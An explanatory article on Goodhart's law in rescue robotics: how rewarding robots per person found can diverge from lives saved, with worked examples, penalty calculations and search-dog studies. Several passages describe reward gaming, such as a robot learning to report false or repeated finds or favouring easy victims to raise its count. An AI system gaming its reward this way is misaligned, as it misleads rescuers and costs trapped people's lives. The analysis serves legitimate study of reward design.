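# Goodhart's law and rescue robots rewarded for the number of people they find

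## The reward and the goal behind it

Under Goodhart's law, a statistical link between a measure and a goal tends to break once somebody uses the measure as a target. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who proposed it in 1975 after the Bank of England's troubles with monetary policy, and people now also apply it to public policy and machine learning. The designers of a rescue robot, for example, want it to save lives, and they reward it for each person it finds so that it will search well. The reward depends on the robot's *find count*, the number of people the scoring system credits it with finding. The *true goal* is lives saved, meaning people who survive and would have died without the robot. The find count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that designers use in place of the goal.

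The number of people a robot finds is a reasonable proxy for the number it saves. A person under rubble seldom gets out unless somebody finds them, so a robot that finds more people will usually save more of them. But some ways of finding more people, or appearing to, save nobody, and a robot that keeps getting better at raising its count may discover them.

### One find, step by step

*Search and Rescue Robotics*, by Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues, lists many jobs for rescue robots, including removing rubble, inspecting structures and delivering fluids and medicine to trapped people. The number of people found relates only to search, which means looking through a collapsed structure for victims and hazards.

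Suppose a woman is alive under a fallen staircase. Her body gives off heat, she breathes out carbon dioxide, and she may move or call out. The robot has only these signals to detect her by, and they are unreliable signs of a living person. If she is unconscious, she won't call out and will move little, and a concrete slab can hide her heat. Hot-water pipes, rescuers and people who died an hour ago are also warm.

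The robot's sensors pick up some of this, and software called a detector uses the readings to judge whether somebody is there. Whoever sets the detector's threshold has to trade missed people against *false finds*, which are reports of a person where there is none. A detector that reacts to faint warmth misses fewer people but produces more false finds. Lee, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs*, account for this uncertainty. Their search robot cannot observe what is behind a closed door, so it maintains a probability that a victim is there.

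The robot then reports the woman's position. If it has lost track of its own location, it may put her in the wrong room, or report her again an hour later from the other side of the wall. Murphy and colleagues describe how human searchers guard against bad reports. A team with any indication of a survivor calls another team over to check, and digging starts only if the second team agrees. A *verified find* is a report that someone or something other than the reporting robot has confirmed. A designer can reward the robot for a report without waiting for this confirmation.

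The count then goes up by one, unless it already includes the woman. *PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026) simulates teams of rescue robots and counts each victim once, however many robots detect them. This is easy in the simulator because every victim has a permanent identity and robots register any victim in view without error, but neither condition holds in real rubble.

The last link in the chain is the reward, often a fixed amount per find. The robot can receive it immediately, before any of the work that saves the woman under the staircase. Crews still have to dig her out, which usually takes four to ten hours, according to Murphy and colleagues. Medics have to keep her alive in the meantime, and a hospital has to take her in.

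### How a reward becomes a policy

A *policy* is the rule by which a robot chooses its actions from what it senses. In reinforcement learning, the robot learns this rule by trial and error. The robot, normally a simulated one during training, repeats a search many times. At each step it picks an action, partly at random, and a program calculates the reward. The learning algorithm makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than expected and less probable if it led to less. Later reward counts too, so the robot can become more likely to take thirty steps down an empty corridor if it found a person at the end.

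Dimša and colleagues train one of their robot controllers this way. The policy receives a map of what the robot has seen so far and chooses among five actions: up, down, left, right and wait. Put in words, the reward for each step is

The reward is the number of newly detected victims multiplied by a weight, plus credit for ground covered and a bonus once the team has detected everyone, minus a penalty for each step and penalties for collisions.

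This sum has no term for rescue, and the algorithm receives only the total, without the designers' reasons for writing the sum. In an early version, Dimša and colleagues also subtracted reward for exposure to fire and risky ground. This produced inactive robots, presumably because a robot that stays put incurs few such penalties, and the team removed those terms.

A trained policy does not earn all the reward available to it, though. On 250 test maps, the finished policy detected 77% of victims on average and ran into obstacles or victims 117.7 times per run, even though the reward penalised every collision. A policy this clumsy might well miss a loophole in its reward that a better one would find. The two differ in *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard, and over how many options, a system searches for a higher score.

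A robot can apply such pressure without any training. Lee and colleagues built a planner that receives a fixed reward for each victim it identifies. Before it moves, it simulates many possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected long-term reward. If the reward has a loophole, the planner can find it by looking ahead, just as a robot in training can find it by trial and error.

### Why designers reward a count

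Rewarding the robot for lives saved would make the reward match the goal, but this would be hard to do. The outcome is known late, because digging takes hours and a rescued person may still die. According to Murphy and colleagues, people freed more than 48 hours after a disaster are unlikely to survive beyond a few weeks in hospital. The outcome also depends on other people's work, so a perfect search may save nobody if an excavator breaks down. The most serious problem is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the robot. A man it found on top of the rubble might have walked out anyway. Finds are far more useful to an algorithm learning to tell good actions from bad ones, because a find happens within seconds and may happen several times in one run.

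In simulations, designers can reward more than finding victims. The simulated victims in *DC-Ada* (2026), a study of robot teams with mixed sensors, lose health over time, and the program rewards robots separately for finding and rescuing them. However, a victim counts as "rescued" as soon as a robot comes within a certain distance, which is shorter than the distance for "found". That may be a better proxy for survival, but it still omits digging victims out and treating them in hospital.

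In another experiment, Dimša and colleagues put teams of four robots on 100 simulated maps with ten victims each. Only one robot in each team could lead people to an exit. Teams with a central coordinator explored faster than teams without one but rescued fewer people, 2.21 per run against 2.83. The experiment did not isolate the cause. Nobody had trained these robots on a find count, and they planned their moves mainly to cover new ground. The result is therefore evidence that better search need not bring more rescues, even when no robot is exploiting its reward. A designer who looked only at the search figures would have chosen the teams that rescued fewer people.

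### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) calls the law a "jocular footnote", written for a conference that the Reserve Bank of Australia held in 1975. It grew out of events at the Bank of England, where Goodhart and colleagues had found a fairly stable relation between the demand for money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for abolishing direct controls on bank lending in 1971, reasoning that interest rates alone could keep money growth in check. Their equation failed within a couple of years of being estimated, when broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than the equation implied.

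Critics blamed this on lax policy, but Goodhart attributes much of it to the new rules, under which banks competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Doing so inflates the measure and has little other effect. The footnote was prompted by the broader observation that equations of this kind failed in most developed countries in those years, and that the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the central bank's preferred measure of money. In Britain, the equation for the narrower measure, which the Bank had not preferred, continued to hold.

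Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, quote Goodhart's formulation as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart left out "tend to" when he recalled the sentence in 1997, but the weaker version that includes it is safer. Most people know the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) credits that wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, and McIntyre (2000) adds that Strathern was following an earlier discussion by Keith Hoskin. Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, was writing about audits of British universities, which examined the universities' provision for teaching more than the students' education.

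When a robot learns from the number of people it finds, that number is its target from the start. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* points out that training a deep learning system means optimising a measure, so the measure is the target by definition. The popular wording of Goodhart's law suggests instead that a measure is at first only a measure and becomes a target later.

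Campbell's law, named after the American social scientist Donald Campbell, is closely related to Goodhart's law and arguably older. It holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more subject it will be to "corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Rewarding a robot for its find count can therefore cause two separate harms. The count can become wrong, for instance because it includes false finds. The search can also get worse while the count stays accurate, because the robot goes where people are easy to find.

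Manheim and Garrabrant complain that by now "Goodhart's law" covers so much that its meaning has become unclear, and they separate four mechanisms, which often occur together:

- Regressional Goodhart: choosing whatever scores highest on a proxy also chooses for the errors in it.
- Extremal Goodhart: pushing a proxy to unusual values reaches conditions where its old link to the goal does not hold.
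- Causal Goodhart: acting to raise the proxy changes or bypasses the causes that tied it to the goal.
- Adversarial Goodhart: an agent with different aims, often aims that the reward itself created, exploits the proxy.

### Gaming, error and cheating

*Gaming*, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, is behaviour that raises the proxy without serving the true goal, whether or not it is intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The designers had tied the reward to the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to the task description, because the learning algorithm had done its job of finding a way to get reward.

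An honest error differs from gaming, though a single instance of each can look the same. A robot that mistakes a water heater for a person has made an honest error if it would have done so under any reward. But if each such mistake earns a reward, and after another month of training the robot spends most of its time in boiler rooms, it is gaming the reward. Each report still looks like the original mistake, but the reward now produces the pattern. Designers can test for this by no longer rewarding unconfirmed reports, retraining the robot, and checking whether it still seeks out boiler rooms.

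People cheat, in the ordinary sense, when they know what the rules are for and deliberately get round them, as an operator would by entering victims who do not exist. A trained policy can game its reward without such knowledge. Calling its behaviour cheating also suggests the wrong remedy, because the reward is what needs correcting.

### A building with thirty people

In a hypothetical example, a collapsed building holds 30 people. Eighteen are on the surface of the rubble and would survive without the robot. Eight are trapped and will die unless someone finds them. Four are dead. The people are spread unevenly between the building's two wings.

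| | On the surface | Trapped | Dead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East wing | 16 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| West wing | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Whole building | 18 | 8 | 4 | 30 |

A robot that reported every person once would score 30 finds, or 26 if the rules credit only living people. At most 8 of those finds could save a life, and only if crews dig the people out in time.

The figures are invented, but the proportions are plausible. Murphy and colleagues estimate that 80% of survivors in urban disasters lie on the surface or in plain view, and the share in this building is close to that if crews rescue four or five of the eight trapped people. In many real collapses, most victims are inside the rubble, but here no more than 12 of the 30 are out of sight, even if all four of the dead lie deep in the west wing.

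## False and repeated finds

In the building with thirty people, 26 are alive, but a robot's find count could go well above 26 because it will mistake some hot-water pipes for people and report some people more than once. Many of these errors are unintentional, but the reward also affects how often they happen, because it determines whether a doubtful report is worth making.

### Missed people and false finds

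A detector typically gives each spot a score for how much it resembles a person, and the robot reports every spot that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold therefore usually adds both true and false finds. A detector's *recall* is the share of the people present that it reports.

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, measured this trade-off for search drones. They trained a small standard detector, YOLO11n, on photographs from mountain search exercises and tested it at locations it had not seen. Loosening the detection threshold raised the share of people it found from 45.1% to 53.1%, but also raised false detections from 0.87 to 1.68 per image. Across the 1,582 test images, which showed 3,091 people, the detector found roughly 250 more people and made roughly 1,300 more false detections, about five for each extra person.

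Venkat and Anjali aimed for 0.5 and 1.0 false detections per image. They chose each threshold at a location where they could count the errors, but at new locations the detector produced 1.7 times as many false detections as they intended. In an earlier run it produced more than three times as many. Rescuers would have the same difficulty, because nobody can calibrate a detector on the rubble of a building before it collapses.

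A threshold is useful only if people tend to score higher than pipes and rocks. *AegisBench* (2026) alters the images in two standard search datasets to imitate floods, wildfires, storms and earthquakes. Low light reduced recall to zero for all three detectors tested, whatever the threshold. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that search forest images for whatever an operator types in. At a threshold of 0.25, one detector reported about 21 people per image in images with nobody in them. Searching for lost belongings as well as people could remove some of these false detections, but it could also make a detector miss a real person.

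A detector that scores well on test images can still do badly in the field. Venkat and Anjali describe one that found 84% of the people in a benchmark, with 78.6% of its detections correct. Manzini and Murphy then ran it on 18,759 frames from the wilderness search for Patricia Wu-Murad. It labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people, missed members of the search team, and produced no useful lead. A drone built by Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber did far better, finding 38 of 42 hidden people in 17 field experiments with one false alert. But it flew at about 35 metres and one metre per second, combining thermal images as it flew, and covered only about six hectares in eight flights.

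### When a report pays

Suppose a true find earns the robot 1 and a false find costs it *c*. If the probability that a spot holds a living person is *p*, a report earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

and silence earns nothing. Reporting therefore pays when *p* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If false finds cost nothing, the right-hand side is zero, and every spot with any chance of holding a person is worth reporting.

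Suppose the robot's heat sensor picks out 100 warm spots in the building with thirty people, and the rules credit only living people. Twenty spots give a strong signal, and each has a 0.9 probability of being a living person. The other eighty are faint, and each has a 0.1 probability. On average, 18 of the strong spots and 8 of the faint ones are living people. For simplicity, take these to be the 18 people on the surface and the 8 who are trapped.

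| Cost of a false find (*c*) | Report if *p* exceeds | Spots reported | People found | False finds | Trapped people unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 26 | 74 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 100 | 26 | 74 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 8 |

With no penalty, 74 of the robot's 100 reports are false. A penalty as large as the reward cuts the false finds to 2, but the robot then leaves all 8 trapped people unreported, and they are the only people in the building whose lives depend on it. Staying silent earns the robot more under this reward, because reporting a faint spot would earn 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8, on average. With a penalty of 0.05, it reports everything again. The robot stops reporting faint spots once the penalty *c* rises above 1/9, where the average gain from reporting one is zero.

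The penalty of 0.05 leaves the same 74 false finds, but it can prevent reports that are very unlikely to be right. Suppose the robot could also report a thousand patches of slightly warm rubble, each with one chance in a thousand of hiding somebody. With no penalty, it would report them all and find one more person on average, whereas with a penalty of 0.05 it would report none.

The calculation assumes that somebody checks the reports, because otherwise false finds cannot be identified. If the robot earns 1 for every report, including false ones, this is equivalent to setting *c* at −1, and the robot gains by reporting a person even where there is only bare concrete.

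A trained policy can learn to report faint spots without calculating any probabilities, because training favours those reports if they increase its reward on average.

### What a false find should cost

The penalty should match what a false find costs the rescue. Let *V* be the value of a true find, after subtracting the cost of confirming it, and let *K* be the cost of a wasted check. The designers want a report when *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*K*, or equivalently when *p* > *K* / (*K* + *V*). The robot's own rule is *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*), and the two agree when

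*c* = *K* / *V*

So *c* should equal the cost of a wasted check relative to the value of a find.

For example, suppose a check takes a crew 15 minutes, and the crew would otherwise save one life for every ten hours of work. A wasted check loses an average of 0.025 lives. If half of the trapped people the robot finds survive because of it, each of those finds saves an average of 0.5 lives, so *c* should be 0.025/0.5, or 0.05. Checking the 80 faint spots wastes 72 checks, or 18 hours, in which the crew would have saved 1.8 lives elsewhere. The other 8 checks find people and save 4 lives, so the robot with 74 false finds is doing what its designers should want.

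If each check instead meant two hours of moving rubble, a wasted one would lose 0.2 lives and *c* should be 0.4. Checking the faint spots would then lose more than 14 lives to save the same 4. The right number of false finds depends on how many lives each one loses, and a low number can be a sign that the robot isn't reporting some of the people it detects.

The same reasoning applies to the YOLO11n figures. The looser threshold adds about five false detections for each extra person detected, so it is worth using if the harm from a wasted check is less than about a fifth of the benefit of a find. That is probably true if checking means glancing at a photograph, but may well be false if it means sending a team up a mountain.

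*K* changes during a search. The first wasted check may matter little if the crew is idle, while the fiftieth delays a busy crew's next rescue. Venkat and Anjali calculate that a drone processing two frames a second would produce about 77 false detections a minute, even with a second model on the ground rechecking its best candidates. Many of these would be the same object in successive frames, but an operator could not examine them one by one. A fixed penalty set for a quiet search would be too low for a search with this many false detections.

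The robot's probabilities can also be wrong. If spots it rates at 10% hold a person only 3% of the time in a new kind of building, it will report far too many of them, even with the right penalty. Thresholds drifted between locations in the drone tests, which suggests that such errors would be common. Designers could instead reward the robot for stating accurate probabilities and let the crews decide which spots to check. Organisers of some rescue robot competitions have kept the simpler penalty for false finds.

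### False alerts by detection dogs

Detection dogs also earn rewards, usually toys, food or praise, for their finds, and experimenters have counted the dogs' mistakes. A dog reports a find with an *alert*, a trained signal such as barking or lying down.

In *Quantifying Search Dog Effectiveness in a Terrestrial Search And Rescue Environment*, Greatbatch, Gosling and Allen (2015) hid people 25 to 30 metres from footpaths and sent out ten search dogs with their handlers, over 25 runs. The dogs found 76.4% of the people, but scored 62.9% on a measure that also accounts for false alerts. Most dogs that gave false alerts gave only one or two, but one dog gave them almost every 100 metres.

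According to Greatbatch and colleagues, some assessments of search dogs consider false alerts without directly penalising them. Some assessors accept an alert as valid when nobody is there, because the dog may have found a useful pool of scent. One British association requires dogs to be 100% effective to pass. If assessors apply this requirement mainly to missed people, *c* is close to zero and a doubtful alert is worth giving. Some standards for disaster dogs are stricter, allowing only one false alert per run.

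Search dogs also show the trade-off between misses and false alerts. *Effects of training paradigms on performance of search dogs* (Lit, 2004) compared 11 dogs trained to find only living people with 12 cross-trained dogs, which also searched for human remains on a separate command. Neither the handlers nor the observers knew what was hidden. When the area held no human scent, the cross-trained dogs gave false alerts in 15 of 24 runs and the live-only dogs in 3 of 22. When it held a living person, the cross-trained dogs failed to alert in 1 of 24 runs and the live-only dogs in 8 of 22. The cross-trained dogs behaved as if they had a lower threshold for alerting, although in five of the 24 runs with a living person they mistakenly gave the alert for remains.

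Lit's experiment did not establish why the cross-trained dogs were so ready to alert. Lit suggests that they may have done fewer unrewarded searches in training. That would fit the reporting rule, because a dog that has seldom searched an empty area has had little chance to learn that silence can be correct. Lit also notes that a false alert at a disaster may lead rescuers to take serious risks digging for a survivor who isn't there.

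In *Explosive detection canines in the field*, Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025) tested 56 explosives-dog teams at three sites. The group with the highest rate of correct alerts also had the most false alerts, at rates of 13% in certification tests and 15% in more realistic scenarios. The most cautious group had false alert rates of 6% and 7%. Karpinsky and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have differed in their willingness to call an alert rather than in their ability to recognise explosives. They add that more false alarms may be acceptable in this work because a cautious team could declare an area clear when it contains a bomb.

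Rewards can also teach a dog to look for the wrong thing. In the same study, permanent markers and anti-static bags drew the most false alerts. Trainers use the markers to label samples and the bags to store explosives, so a dog may often have smelled them just before a reward. Similarly, Greatbatch and colleagues suspect that search dogs that react to rotting wood do so because trainers often hide people behind log piles. A robot trained in buildings where survivors were usually near radiators could learn to react to radiators in the same way. Penalising false finds would discourage this only if the training also included radiators with nobody nearby.

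The best-known study of false alerts, *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011), tested 18 drug and explosives dog teams in a church. Each team did two sets of four brief searches. The experimenters told the handlers that each room might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper marked the scent in two of the rooms. There were no drugs or explosives anywhere, but the handlers called 225 alerts in 144 searches.

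In the rooms with red paper, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than at the sausage and tennis balls that the experimenters had hidden to distract the dogs (UC Davis, 2011). The average number of alerts did not differ between the four conditions, though, so the paper seems mainly to have affected where handlers reported alerts. Handlers may have expected scent in every room because of what the experimenters had told them. The observers recorded only what the handlers reported, so the results could reflect either dogs responding to their handlers or handlers misreading their dogs. Lit said the results do not show that such teams cannot do their job.

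Handlers' knowledge made less difference in a later experiment, reported in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (DeChant, Ford and Hall, 2020). Twenty professional and 39 sport teams searched three areas, the last of them empty. About half of the handlers were told that there were exactly two hidden targets in total, which had no detectable effect on false alerts. In the empty area, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams gave at least one false alert. But informed and uninformed handlers reported similar expectations of finding something there, so the instructions may not have changed what they believed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the effect of handlers' beliefs, but fairly good evidence that false alerts are common even when nobody deceives handlers about where the scent is.

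A human check on a robot's reports is not necessarily independent. An operator who expects to find a survivor in a certain room may too readily accept a doubtful report of one there.

### One person counted twice

Unlike a false find, a repeated find involves a real person, but one who has already been reported. This can happen when a robot loses track of its own position, or when two robots whose maps do not line up report the same man from opposite sides of a wall. A robot may also report a woman in one room and report her again after she walks into the next.

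A scoring program can guard against this by merging reports that lie close together. Suppose it merges any two reports within two metres of each other. If the robot's estimate of its position has drifted by three metres, it can get credit for the same person twice. Widening the distance to five metres would fix that, but it would also merge reports of different people three or four metres apart. A parent and child lying side by side would count as one find at either distance, unless the robot could tell them apart by something other than position. The merging distance is another threshold where reducing one error increases the other.

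Venkat and Anjali treat a second detection of the same person in one image as a duplicate and count it as neither a hit nor a false alarm. This works because they know where each person is in the image. Search dogs may be a better guide to a real search. Greatbatch and colleagues twice saw a dog alert at a spot where somebody had hidden in an earlier run. They suggest that scent had lingered, although poor training might also explain it. A trapped person's body heat could similarly leave a warm patch after rescuers have carried them away.

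The penalty for false finds does not prevent repeated ones if the scorers check only whether a person is there. Reporting a known survivor again is then the safest report a robot can make, with *p* close to 1. If the robot gets credit for her each time, it could raise its count faster by returning to her than by searching an unexplored corridor.

The obvious remedy is to treat a repeat as a false find. The probability in the rule then becomes the chance that the spot holds somebody no robot has yet reported. Suppose a spot has a 0.9 chance of holding a person, and a 0.7 chance that the person, if there, is already on the list. The chance of a new person is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. The robot would not report the spot with *c* = 1, but would with *c* = 0.05. Robots that share a list can estimate this chance better, but radio links in a collapsed building may be poor.

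### High counts and the errors in them

Errors in single reports add up to errors in the count, and designers often choose between policies by comparing counts. The policy with the highest count has probably been good at searching, and it has probably also benefited from errors in its favour. This is regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant model it as

proxy = goal + noise

where the noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. They call it the most fundamental of the Goodhart effects, because any inexact measure produces it.

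To isolate counting errors, let the goal *G* be the number of different living people a policy really finds, leaving aside whether finding them saves them. Let *M* be its count. If *G* is also normally distributed and independent of the noise, and the noise averages zero, the expected goal for a policy with a count of *m* is

E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = μ + *k*(*m* − μ), with *k* = σ²(*G*) / (σ²(*G*) + σ²(noise))

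Here μ is the average of *G* over all policies, σ² is the variance, a measure of spread, and *k* is the share of the variation in counts that comes from real differences between policies. If false and repeated finds add, say, three to the average count, designers can first subtract three from every count.

Suppose policies really find 12 people on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. Then *k* is 9 / (9 + 16), or 0.36. A policy with a count of 22 is 10 above the average, but designers should expect it to have really found only 12 + 0.36 × 10, or 15.6 people, and the other 6.4 to be errors in its favour.

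The overestimate grows as designers choose from more policies. If they test 10 and keep the one with the highest count, that count will average about 19.7, but the policy will have found an average of about 14.8 people. If they test 100, the averages will be about 24.5 and 16.5, so the overestimate grows from about 5 people to 8.

This may hardly count as a failure, though, since the best of 100 policies is still better than the best of 10. *Constructing Goodhart*, a post on formalising the law, raises this objection by quoting John Maxwell, who argues that you should still maximise the proxy as hard as you can if it is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size. Garrabrant's earlier *Goodhart Taxonomy* agrees that the highest-scoring option remains the best choice when regressional Goodhart is the only problem, and calls it by far the most benign of the four kinds of Goodhart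 effect.

The objection is correct under its assumptions, but the count is still a misleading forecast. A rescue service that expected 24.5 finds per building would plan for the wrong number of stretchers and medics. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends using a second proxy, with independent errors, to estimate how good the chosen option is. Running the chosen policy in new buildings would remove the part of its count that was luck, but the policy would still make the errors it makes everywhere, such as reporting every boiler as a person. Someone therefore also has to establish who was actually there.

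The advice to pick the highest count also depends on the noise being similar for every policy. Suppose one policy reports cautiously and has noise with a standard deviation of 1, while another reports anything warm and has noise with a standard deviation of 6. Both come from groups that really find 12 people on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If the cautious policy has a count of 18, its *k* is 0.9 and designers should expect 17.4 real finds. If the other has a count of 20, its *k* is 0.2 and they should expect only 13.6. The policy with the lower count is better by nearly four expected finds. Occasional enormous errors can also make the highest count the wrong choice, even when the errors are independent of the goal.

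Of the model's assumptions, independence is the one a rewarded robot is most likely to break. In the model, errors happen to a policy and designers select among the results. But a robot in training can learn to make more errors if they raise its reward, and without a penalty for false finds, training does not discourage them. *Constructing Goodhart* argues that real harm usually requires a trade-off in which raising the proxy uses up something else that matters. Its example is a Soviet factory that produces more nails by making them uselessly small. Similarly, once the rescue robot has reported the 20 strong spots, it can add to its count only by sending crews to faint ones, and each false find there uses up time that the crews could have spent digging.

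## Which people the count favours

A count of finds can mislead even when it is accurate. Suppose a robot searches a building with thirty people inside, a second team confirms every find, nobody is counted twice, and only living people earn the robot credit. The robot still gets the same credit for finding a man sitting on top of the rubble as for finding a woman running out of air beneath it, and nothing else it does affects its reward.

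### East wing or west wing

Suppose the robot has time to search only one wing. It will find everyone alive there, and crews will dig out everyone it finds trapped.

| Wing searched | Living people found | Would have survived anyway | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| West | 8 | 2 | 6 |

A robot rewarded for its count goes to the east wing, where it earns more than twice as much but saves a third as many people. Rewarding it for finding the dead as well would not change this, because it would still find only 12 people in the west wing.

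Over many training runs, the robot would learn what sort of place yields the most finds per hour, usually one where people are in plain view.

Designers could give a smaller reward for finding people on the surface, much as some competitions have given extra points for harder areas. If finding a trapped person scores 1 and finding a person on the surface scores *w*, the east wing is worth 16*w* + 2 and the west wing is worth 2*w* + 6. The robot goes west if *w* is below 2/7, so a rough choice of *w* would work here, provided the robot can tell who is trapped.

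The count does harm here only because the robot doesn't have time to search both wings. If it did, it would find all 26 living people and save all 8 who need rescuing, whatever the discount.

### Who gets out, and when

Most rescues happen in the first 24 hours after an earthquake, according to the Associated Press' *After an earthquake, how long can trapped people survive?* (2026). *Major Earthquakes of the Past Decade (2000-2010)* cites a comparison of earlier earthquakes in China, Italy and Armenia, where 85–95% of the people who came out of the rubble alive did so within a day.

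The people who are easiest to free get out first, so these figures do not give the odds of surviving a day under rubble. Figures on deaths are more direct, but they vary between disasters. *Mortality in the L'Aquila (Central Italy) Earthquake of 6 April 2009* notes that 95% of deaths in the southern Italian earthquake of 1980 were among trapped people who died before anyone could free them. At L'Aquila, long entrapment was not a major cause of death.

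*Earthquake victims in focus*, a study of intensive care patients after the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, found no statistically significant link between time under the rubble and death. One patient who had been trapped for 222 hours recovered enough to move to an ordinary ward. But everyone in the study had lived long enough to reach intensive care, so it cannot show how many people died waiting for rescue.

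Professional teams free only a small share of survivors. After the Lushan earthquake in China, 82% of the victims surveyed had got out by themselves and 1% had help from a professional team, according to *Investigating Lushan Earthquake Victims’ Individual Behavior Response and Rescue Organization*. *Management of Crush Syndrome Casualties after Disasters* reports that untrained neighbours rescued most of the survivors in Armenia in 1988, while Russian experts freed 2.6% and foreign teams less than 1%. INSARAG, an international network of urban search and rescue teams, counts about 300 lives saved in Türkiye in 2023 by some 5,000 rescuers in 90 teams, or about one for every 17 rescuers.

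The main reason is probably that the teams arrive late. *Evaluation of the demographic characteristics and general health status of earthquake survivors* surveyed one Turkish district after the 2023 earthquake. Of 331 survivors who had been under debris, 85% were out within eight hours, and only seven reported being there for two days or more. The pattern is the same in avalanches, but on a shorter timescale. In Switzerland between 1981 and 2020, companions took a median of 10 minutes to get a buried person out, while organised teams took 90. People rescued by companions were 2.9 times as likely to survive (*Avalanche Survival Rates in Switzerland, 1981-2020*). Some of that difference may be because the teams get the deeper burials.

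If all 18 people on the surface have left by the time the robot reaches the example building, 2 living people remain in the east wing and 6 in the west, so the count and the true goal both favour going west. A count of living people therefore misdirects a robot most in the first hours, when many people are still on the surface and those underneath have the best chance of surviving.

### What the reward leaves out

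Some trapped people can wait much longer for rescue than others. The Associated Press mentions a teenager and his grandmother who survived nine days in their flattened home in Japan, and a girl in Haiti who survived fifteen. Survival depends on injuries, air, water, temperature and whether the person is in a pocket free of debris.

Suppose one person is in such a pocket and could wait two days, while another is bleeding and needs a tourniquet within the hour. The robot can reach the first person in 30 minutes and the bleeding person by minute 75, or the bleeding person in 40 minutes and the first by minute 85. It finds two people either way, but only the slower order saves both. If the reward includes a penalty for each step, as the one used by Dimša and colleagues does, the robot earns slightly more by taking the faster order and letting the bleeding person die.

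Each find also counts the same, however hard the person is to reach. Murphy and colleagues point out that small ground robots can enter gaps too narrow or dangerous for people and dogs. The robots are therefore most useful deep inside the rubble. But if a find on the surface takes five minutes and one deep inside takes an hour, the robot receives twelve times as much reward per hour by searching the surface, where rescuers could see the victims without it.

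A robot can also do harm while it searches, for example by moving too fast and bringing down more of the building. Murphy and colleagues say a search should aim to be fast and complete without adding to the risk for victims or rescuers. A designer can add penalties for causing harm, but small ones may not prevent it. In the reward that Dimša and colleagues used, detecting a new victim adds 10, bumping into a victim subtracts 1 and hitting an obstacle subtracts 0.1. Counting only these terms, a robot that bumped into nine people on its way to finding one more would still gain 1.

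The same team tested a shield, a program that checks each move the policy proposes and switches to a cautious planner if the move looks unsafe. Collisions with obstacles and victims fell from 117.7 per run to zero. The share of victims detected also fell, from 77% to 71%, though the margins of error overlap. A designer who looked only at the number of victims found would leave the shield off. The simulator does not model injuries or falling rubble, so the experiment cannot show how many people the collisions would have killed.

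Crews also need to know where to dig. If a robot reports a position to within three metres instead of one, the area they may have to search is nine times as large, but the find count is the same. Crews need to know the person's condition too. Joseph Barbera, an emergency response expert quoted by the Associated Press, says some survivors need treatment before anyone moves them, because toxins from crushed muscle can send them into shock once they are free.

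In the experiment by Dimša and colleagues in which better search went with fewer rescues, only one of the four robots could lead people out, and only its sightings created rescue tasks. The other three could detect a victim and add to the team's detections without anyone being sent to help.

Finally, a robot that searches an empty wing earns no reward, although knowing that the wing is empty can be valuable. Rescue teams mark each gap in the rubble with the time they searched it and what they found, so that others do not repeat the work. According to *Surviving Collapsed Structure Entrapment after Earthquakes* (2012), searches usually continue for many days after the last live rescue, which can divert resources from survivors who are not trapped.

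Suppose, as before, that a crew saves one life for every ten hours of work. If a robot reliably shows that a wing is empty and spares the crew 20 hours there, it saves two lives, as many as it would by finding everyone in the east wing. Reliability matters because a robot rewarded for declaring areas empty could do so without searching them properly. Dimša and colleagues reward the ground covered, which is a partial remedy, and search theory offers more exact measures of how thorough a search has been.

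### Extremal Goodhart in two forms

Even if more finds went with more lives saved in past searches, the count can be a poor proxy for lives saved when it reaches unusual values. This failure is called extremal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways it can happen, which they call model insufficiency and change in regime.

In model insufficiency, the assumed relation between proxy and goal is too simple, but the error is small in the cases people have seen. Suppose earlier robots searched buildings like the example evenly, finding about half of each group of living people. They found 9 people on the surface and 4 who were trapped, so 13 finds saved 4 lives. Robots that searched more or less of the building gave the same ratio, and the designers concluded that

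lives saved = (4/13) × finds

In this building, the number of lives saved equals the number of *trapped* people found. The designers' formula gives the same result as long as robots search evenly. By that formula, a robot that goes east for its 18 finds should save about 5.5 lives, but it saves 2. The building hasn't changed, but the optimisation has produced a mix of finds that the earlier robots never produced. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of fitting a simple curve to data in which the more complicated terms are too small to notice, and then selecting for extreme values, where those terms matter.

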